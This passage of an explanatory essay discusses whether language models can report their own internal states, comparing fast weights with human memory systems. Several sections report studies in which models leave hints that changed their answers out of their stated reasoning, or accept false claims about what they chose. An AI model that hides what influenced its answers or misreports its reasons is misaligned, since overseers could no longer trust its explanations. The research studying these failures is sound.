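The adapter does far better than asking the model directly, but in the hardest test on Gemma it barely beats giving the same answer every time. The probe does about as well overall, and a probe's output isn't usually considered a self-report. Although an adapter turns internal states into first-person sentences, it may be closer to a measuring instrument than to a model's account of itself.

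### Explaining a single answer

A model may also give a reason for a particular answer. To check it, testers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint has influenced it, and the testers check whether the model mentioned the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

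In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Such figures also depend on how answers are classified. In Young's earlier work, three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates almost 13 percentage points apart.

Reasoning models write a draft, which users may not see, before they write an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the draft with the answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer.

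| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the draft only | 55.4% |
| In both | about 32% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In most of these cases, the model left something out of its final answer that it had already written down. These omissions are failures to disclose, and they are little evidence about what the model can access. Only the case in the last row could resemble that of the students who explained their choice of Tide without mentioning the words they had memorized, and even there the model may have registered the hint without writing about it.

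According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models without special training almost never named the hint when testers asked them afterwards why they had chosen an answer. Training in explanation helped a model with 397 billion parameters but not one with 8 billion. After training, the larger model did about as well as an outside model that read the same transcript, so it may also have been inferring its reasons from the transcript.

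A language model can report an influence on its answer and still follow it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a training method that rewards reasoning for its causal effect on the answer. In its published examples, the trained model reports that the question's metadata contains an answer and then gives that answer, even though it is wrong and the model had answered correctly without the hint.

### Choice blindness in models

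In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) adapted the swapped-photograph experiment to rating AI answers. Fifty people chose the better of two replies and then explained their choice, but in some trials the screen presented the rejected reply as their choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps.

Wu then told 15 models, in a friendly tone, that they had preferred the reply they had actually rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time. One model had argued that a reply was unhelpful and repetitive, but praised it as focused and clear after Wu said the model had preferred it.

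Most of the models did better than the people, but they had an advantage because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. Wu tested this by having them state only the choice. Acceptance of swaps then rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one, while six still caught nearly every swap. The abstract's statement that blindness rose from near zero to over 50% is true of DeepSeek-R1 (from 1.5% to 51.7%) but not of models in general. Even without the reasons, the models could still see their original choice in the conversation.

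When Wu correctly reported the models' choice but urged them to reconsider, they typically changed their answer about 91% of the time. Many of the same models had just corrected a false report of their choice, so they could still identify their original answer when they changed it.

A closer match to the human experiment would remove the first choice from the text and leave only its effect on the weights.

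### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether a model can report what its fast weights contain, where the contents came from or how they affect an answer. The fine-tuning experiments change slow weights or adapters, and the experiments with hints and swaps leave the evidence where the model can reread it. One of Young's 12 models, Qwen3.5, has fast weights, but its attention cache also held the hint.

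In the fine-tuning results, a rank-1 adapter is enough for a model to describe a tendency. Each write to fast weights is also a rank-1 change, which suggests that a text could change the fast weights in a way that affects both what a model chooses and how it describes itself. However, the two changes are similar only in form. Training found an adapter with that effect through many small steps, while a fast-weight layer computes each write in one step from a single token.

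Where a preference is stored in the network may also affect whether a model can report it. If Atkinson and colleagues are right that a preference must be available in fairly early layers to be reported, then TTT-E2E is poorly suited to self-report, because it updates only the last quarter of its blocks. A preference it learned from a book could influence its choices but enter the computation too late to affect its descriptions of itself. Qwen3.5 has delta-rule layers in both halves of its network, so it should be more likely to report such a preference. Meta-learning could make this prediction wrong by preparing the late layers to guide both choices and self-descriptions.

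The proposed oboe test clears the attention cache but keeps the fast weights. It could check this if the text instilled a preference instead of naming an instrument. Testers would compare the model's choices with its description of them, ask what AI models in general would choose, and put the same questions to a copy with its fast weights reset. If only the model that kept its fast weights described the new preference, and described it as its own rather than as typical of AI models, its report would pass the test that ordinary self-descriptions failed.

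## Whether fast weights resemble habit memory or the hippocampus

Until someone tests what a model can report from its fast weights, comparisons with the brain are one of the few ways to predict the result. People can usually describe memories that the hippocampus helped to form, but they often cannot describe their habits, which can form without it. If fast weights clearly worked like one or the other, we could better guess how much a model can report from them. Researchers have compared language models with both, and with other things in the brain.

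### Rival comparisons

Park argues that language models learn the way people acquire habits. According to Park, both learn gradually from errors, respond automatically, and use dense coding, in which each input activates a large part of the network. When a person learns a habit, the striatum receives dense signals from the cortex. The striatum adjusts its connections according to whether a reward was larger or smaller than expected, much as training adjusts a model's weights after a wrong prediction.

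According to Park, the hippocampus can store an event after a single exposure. One of its regions, the dentate gyrus, represents each event with a small set of active cells, so similar events use different cells. Neuroscientists call this pattern separation. Another region, CA3, links the active cells to one another, so a few of them can later reactivate the rest. Through this process, called pattern completion, the word "summer" might bring back sand, the sound of waves and the smell of a breeze.

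Park's argument is mostly about slow weights, but it also covers Titans, the Google models that train a small network as they read. Park likes how Titans forgets and how it uses surprise to decide how much to store, but objects that its updates follow the gradient of a loss, as habit learning follows errors. Park thinks an artificial explicit memory should store things because they occurred together, whether or not the model predicted them.

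In complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, the neocortex slowly learns general knowledge from many examples, and the hippocampus quickly stores single events. According to Park, the theory's supporters treat language models as counterparts of the neocortex. That leaves the hippocampus without a counterpart, and fast weights are an obvious candidate.

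Park agrees that models need something like a hippocampus, but denies that their slow weights resemble the neocortex. Park objects that people can reverse and combine the facts they know, while fine-tuned models often cannot, and that fine-tuning on new data makes a model lose some of what it knew. Lampinen and colleagues' results weaken the first objection, because their fine-tuned model could reverse some facts that belonged to a larger body of knowledge.

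Irie and Gershman compare fast weights with rapid changes in synapses, the connections between neurons. They speculate that a fast-weight matrix could correspond to the density of AMPA receptors, proteins that carry fast signals across a synapse and whose response can change within seconds. This comparison doesn't favor either habit memory or the hippocampus, since synapses can change in both systems. Reber (2013) notes in *The neural basis of implicit learning and memory* that researchers think lasting changes are possible at virtually every excitatory synapse in the brain.

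Irie and Gershman also show that one learning rule from the hippocampus can be written as a fast-weight update. CA3 supplies the key and the query, the entorhinal cortex supplies the value, and CA1 produces the output. But the fast-weight format can describe many kinds of synaptic change, so this match is only weak evidence about which kind a language model resembles.

Two more of their comparisons make the answer less clear. The first compares training the slow weights to evolution, which gave animals the ability to learn, and updating the fast weights to learning during an animal's life. Fast weights would then correspond to both habit memory and hippocampal memory. The second compares complementary learning systems to models that have both attention and fast weights. Attention retrieves details precisely but over a limited length of text, while fast weights have no such limit but are less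 precise. Irie and Gershman don't say which of the two corresponds to the hippocampus. The attention cache seems the better candidate because it keeps a separate entry for each token.

*Nested Learning* compares ordinary language models, not fast weights, to patients with anterograde amnesia. Behrouz and colleagues write that such a model can draw only on what it learned in training and what is in its context window, just as a patient is aware of only the distant past and the present moment. As a remedy, they propose memories that update at different speeds.

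The comparison between language models and amnesic patients overstates what the models retain. H.M. got better at mirror drawing over three days, although he did not remember practicing. An ordinary language model starts every conversation with the same weights, so without saved notes it keeps neither facts nor skills from the last one. A model whose fast weights are reset between conversations also loses both.

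### Comparing the features

The table compares delta-rule fast weights, the kind in Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, with habits and with memories that depend on the hippocampus. The descriptions of human memory mostly follow Park.

| | Habits | Hippocampal memory | Delta-rule fast weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures needed | Many | One can be enough | One can be enough |
| Similar items | Overlap | Kept apart | Overlap if their keys do |
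| Response to part of a cue | A learned response | The rest of the event | A weaker or blended value |
| What drives the change | Errors in predicting reward | Things occurring together | The difference between the new value and the stored one |
| Time and place | Not stored | Stored with the event | Stored only if the key or value includes them |
| Lifetime | Often years | Often years, with the neocortex gradually taking over | Usually one text or conversation |

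Fast weights resemble the hippocampus in the first row, but learning from one exposure is not unique to the hippocampus. Reber points out that priming usually follows a single exposure, and amnesic patients show priming. Speed therefore distinguishes fast weights from habits, but it doesn't show that fast weights resemble explicit memory.

Park states pattern separation as a requirement that the stored codes $S$ for two events be less similar than the inputs $E$ they came from:

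$$\text{sim}(S_1, S_2) < \text{sim}(E_1, E_2)$$

In the earlier worked example, two keys had a dot product of 0.6, and the additive matrix returned $10 + 0.6 \times 5 = 13$ instead of 10. If a separation step had reduced the dot product to 0.1, the matrix would have returned 10.5. A standard fast-weight layer has no such step, though training could adjust the slow weights to produce keys more distinct than the inputs.

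Zhao and Jones's memory layer is closer to what Park wants, because it uses only eight of its 262,144 slots for each token. But it writes to those slots by gradient descent, which Park regards as a mark of implicit memory. So features that occur together in the hippocampus can occur separately in a machine.

Pattern completion is also partly available. To store an event, Park's proposed memory strengthens the links between all the units that were active at once. If the units for sand, waves and breeze were active together, activating "waves" alone later activates all three, and a threshold can remove weaker activity from other events. A fast-weight layer usually stores one vector under a different one, so a partial key returns a weaker copy of the value and not the rest of the key. However, if the model happened to use the same vector $k$ as both key and value, a partial cue $q$ would return

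$$(k k^\top)\,q = k\,(k^\top q)$$

The matrix returns the whole of $k$, at a strength that depends on how well the cue matches $k$. If the matrix stored several events, it would also return parts of the others.

Knowing what drives the update helps least in predicting what a model can report. The additive rule meets Park's requirement that errors not drive the memory, but the delta rule doesn't, so by this test Schmidhuber's 1992 design is closer to explicit memory than Kimi K3 is. Yet both rules let a model retrieve a value with a matching key, and the delta rule usually does so more accurately, so it would be strange if its memory were the less reportable one.

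Whether a memory includes time and place should matter much more for access to its source. The hippocampus normally binds an event to its setting, while a fast-weight layer does so only if training has made that useful.

Lifetime matches neither column, because fast weights rarely outlast the text that produced them.

### Does the hippocampus always produce memories people can report?

Even if fast weights closely resembled the hippocampus, a model might not be able to report what it had stored in them, because some tasks that people learn without awareness seem to depend on the hippocampus or the cortex around it.

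The best-known example is contextual cueing. People search a screen for a target among many similar shapes. Some layouts repeat, and people gradually get faster at finding the target in those, though they usually can't tell the repeated layouts from new ones. In 1999 Marvin Chun and Elizabeth Phelps found that amnesic patients did not get this benefit. *A Roadmap for Understanding Memory* cites the result as evidence against defining the role of the hippocampus by awareness.

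In 2001 Joseph Manns and Larry Squire gave the same task to patients whose damage was mostly limited to the hippocampal region, and these patients learned normally. Damage to the neighboring cortex, rather than to the hippocampus itself, could explain the earlier failure. This explanation would preserve the link between the hippocampus and awareness, but an unaware form of learning would still depend on the medial temporal lobe, the region Squire assigns to explicit memory in his taxonomy.

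Reber suggests how both kinds of memory could be involved. The medial temporal lobe may have to store the layout first, and priming can then make that layout easier to use without conscious retrieval. He sees a similar pattern when people learn a sentence such as "the haystack was lucky because the parachute failed". Later, "haystack" makes them more likely to complete PAR as "parachute", even if the sentence doesn't come to mind. Amnesic patients show less of this effect, but that could also be because healthy people deliberately remember a little of the sentence.

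In *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning*, Miller, Kennard and colleagues (2024) found a mismatch in the other direction. Their nine patients had damage to CA3 on both sides of the brain and had lost memories of personal events going back about 50 years. The patients watched Japanese characters appear one at a time and counted the bold ones. Nobody told them that the characters followed a repeating sequence of eight, in which each item depended on the two before it.

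Afterwards the participants saw short sequences and judged whether they were old or new. When the characters had appeared at four places on the screen, the patients recognized the old sequences about as well as 18 healthy people did, with a $d'$ of 0.85 compared with 1.02. When all the characters had appeared in one place, the patients did no better than chance, while the healthy group had a $d'$ of 0.80.

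Park credits CA3 with binding the parts of an event together, so damage there should have hurt recognition of both sequences. The patients passed one direct test of sequence memory and failed another that seems quite similar. However, the rest of their hippocampus was mostly intact, and they did normally on standard recognition tests, so they were very different from H.M. The experiment also had no indirect test, so it can't show whether the patients had learned something about the second sequence that they couldn't recognize.

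### Sorting memories by how they work

In 2010 the neuroscientist Katharina Henke proposed classifying memories by the type of processing involved instead of by awareness. Her three types are rapid learning of flexible associations, which needs the hippocampus; slow learning of rigid associations; and rapid learning of single items. On this view, the hippocampus can work without awareness. *Implicit acoustic sequence learning recruits the hippocampus* describes a 2003 experiment in which Henke and colleagues showed people faces with written professions, masked so that the viewers could not consciously see them. When people later guessed which profession went with which face, their answers showed that they had learned some of the pairs.

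Fast weights don't fit neatly into Henke's scheme either. They learn associations rapidly, but a single write is rigid because it links items in only one direction. Testers can measure whether a complete model overcomes this rigidity, so Henke's categories are more useful here than asking which brain region a matrix resembles.

Defenders of the standard taxonomy think the evidence that the hippocampus supports memory without awareness is weak. In *Is the Hippocampus Associated with Implicit Memory?*, Slotnick (2017) argues that damage to the medial temporal lobe typically severely impairs explicit memory but leaves implicit memory almost intact. He adds that explicit memory consistently activates the hippocampus in brain scans, while implicit memory has done so only in a few studies with unusual tasks and analyses.

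Steinkrauss and Slotnick (2024), in *Is implicit memory associated with the hippocampus?*, looked for brain-scanning studies that had ruled out conscious processes and concluded that there was insufficient evidence linking implicit memory to the hippocampus. A participant might become aware of a pattern during the task, or a new picture might attract more attention than an old one, and either could activate the hippocampus. Züst (2024), in *Dismissing the role of the hippocampus in implicit memory is special pleading*, replied that Steinkrauss and Slotnick had defined implicit memory poorly, chosen a narrow set of studies and often failed to explain how those studies were biased.

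Brain scans are unlikely to settle this. As Reber notes, a healthy person may be forming an explicit memory during a task that doesn't require one, so activity in the hippocampus doesn't show that the task depends on it. Studies of patients are better evidence of whether a task needs the hippocampus. They mostly support Slotnick's view, though contextual cueing is hard to reconcile with it.

Reber holds that implicit memory arises wherever brain circuits change with use. One piece of evidence is that researchers have never found an injury that removes all implicit memory and spares explicit memory, which they would expect to find if implicit memory depended on one system. Learning in the circuits used for perception and movement should also be slow and tied to the conditions of practice, since rapid changes could disrupt those functions.

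This comparison suits TTT-E2E well because the model updates some of the same layers that process its text. Each updated block also has a second network that stays fixed, to guard against similar disruption. But if implicit memory is any improvement in a circuit through use, then almost every machine that adapts has some. Fast weights would easily qualify under that definition, so calling them implicit would tell us very little about whether the model can report their contents.

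### Copying, swapping and reading a memory

Testers can copy a model's fast weights, reset them or load them into another conversation, none of which they can do with human habit memory or the hippocampus. Copying lets them ask each question in a fresh copy, as in the proposed oboe test.

In people, the closest thing to resetting fast weights is using a drug to block the hippocampus temporarily. Researchers tried this in 2006 with the sedative midazolam. Volunteers learned that A beats B and B beats C, then had to infer that A beats C. The researchers concluded that making this inference without awareness did not depend on the hippocampus. Greene (2007), in *Implicit transitive inference and the human hippocampus*, objected that the drug may not have shut down the hippocampus, may have affected other regions, and may influence implicit as well as explicit memory. Setting a fast-weight matrix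 to zero avoids these problems because nothing else in the model has to change at that moment. The model may still behave oddly if the matrix is emptied mid-conversation, so a tester would need to check for that.

Researchers have more control over animal brains than human ones. Park cites a 2013 experiment that created a false memory in mice by activating particular cells in the dentate gyrus. Loading one conversation's fast weights into another would be a more complete version of this intervention. Suppose one user complains about a supplier, and a tester loads the resulting fast weights into a second user's conversation without changing its text or attention cache. If the model now ranks that supplier last, the fast weights alone must have caused the change.

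If the tester then asked the model where it got its opinion, it might wrongly say that the second user had complained, because the matrix doesn't necessarily identify whose conversation it came from. A person can mistake a story for her own experience, but she can't acquire a stranger's habits overnight. Moving such states between users would also create a privacy risk for a company, since one person's words could affect another person's answers without appearing anywhere in the text.

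An engineer can also read every number in the matrix, whereas the model gets only the answers to its queries. A person, by contrast, usually knows things about her memories that others can learn only by asking her or watching what she does. The engineer could train a probe to detect from these numbers whether the model's input had mentioned a late delivery. If the probe correctly detected one but the model answered no when asked whether it knew of any, the information would be present but unreported. Psychologists have to infer this indirectly from priming. The probe would not show that the information affected the model's behavior, which would require comparing its behavior with and without resetting the fast weights.

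### The patient or the healthy person

The large released models that use fast weights also have attention layers, so in most conversations they have both a searchable record of everything they have read and a compressed trace of it. In this they resemble healthy people, who, as Reber points out, usually form both kinds of memory at once. The amnesic patient is a natural comparison for fast weights on their own, because his implicit memory works largely without the other kind.

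The two kinds of memory can influence each other in healthy people. They are more likely to think they have seen a word before if it is easier to read than expected, especially when they are guessing. Reber describes a severely amnesic patient who did not benefit in this way. He recognized words no better than chance, even right after using them to complete word stems. In a hybrid model, later attention layers receive the output of each fast-weight layer, so a trace in the fast weights could affect whether the model says it has read something, which is closer to the healthy case than to the patient's.

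Human memory systems can also compete. In one task, people see cards with geometric shapes and learn to predict rain or sunshine, although the same cards don't always lead to the same weather. Amnesic patients learn this at a normal rate. In scans of healthy people, activity rose in part of the striatum while it fell in the medial temporal lobe, which suggests that relying on one system can suppress the other. When Zhao and Jones added their memory layer to models with full attention, training left the new layer almost unused, which is a little like one human memory system suppressing another.

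This matters for the proposed oboe test, in which the tester clears the attention cache and keeps the fast weights. A hybrid model is trained with both, and it may have learned to use attention for most precise recall. If so, clearing the cache is rather like H.M.'s surgery, which removed tissue that the rest of his brain had relied on for 27 years. The model could fail to report the oboe because training never required it to report from its fast weights. A model trained without full attention is more likely to have learned to do so. Testers should therefore run the experiment on both kinds of model before concluding that fast weights are unreportable.

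H.M. is a better comparison when the model can no longer attend to the text, as happens in TTT-E2E once a passage leaves the attention window. The comparison is still imperfect, because H.M. could describe his childhood, while the model's fast weights are also its main way of recalling anything it read early in a long text.

The models people use now might instead fail as healthy people do, by recalling an event but not reporting its influence. The students who had memorized "ocean–moon" could still recall the pair when they explained why they had named Tide, but they talked about the brand or the box. A hybrid model could likewise quote the complaint about a late delivery, correctly identify the user who made it, and still give some other reason for ranking the supplier last. Testers could check for this by leaving the attention cache intact and replacing only the fast weights with those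 from a conversation without the complaint. If the ranking changed but the explanation stayed the same, the explanation would be leaving out the influence of an event the model could still recall.
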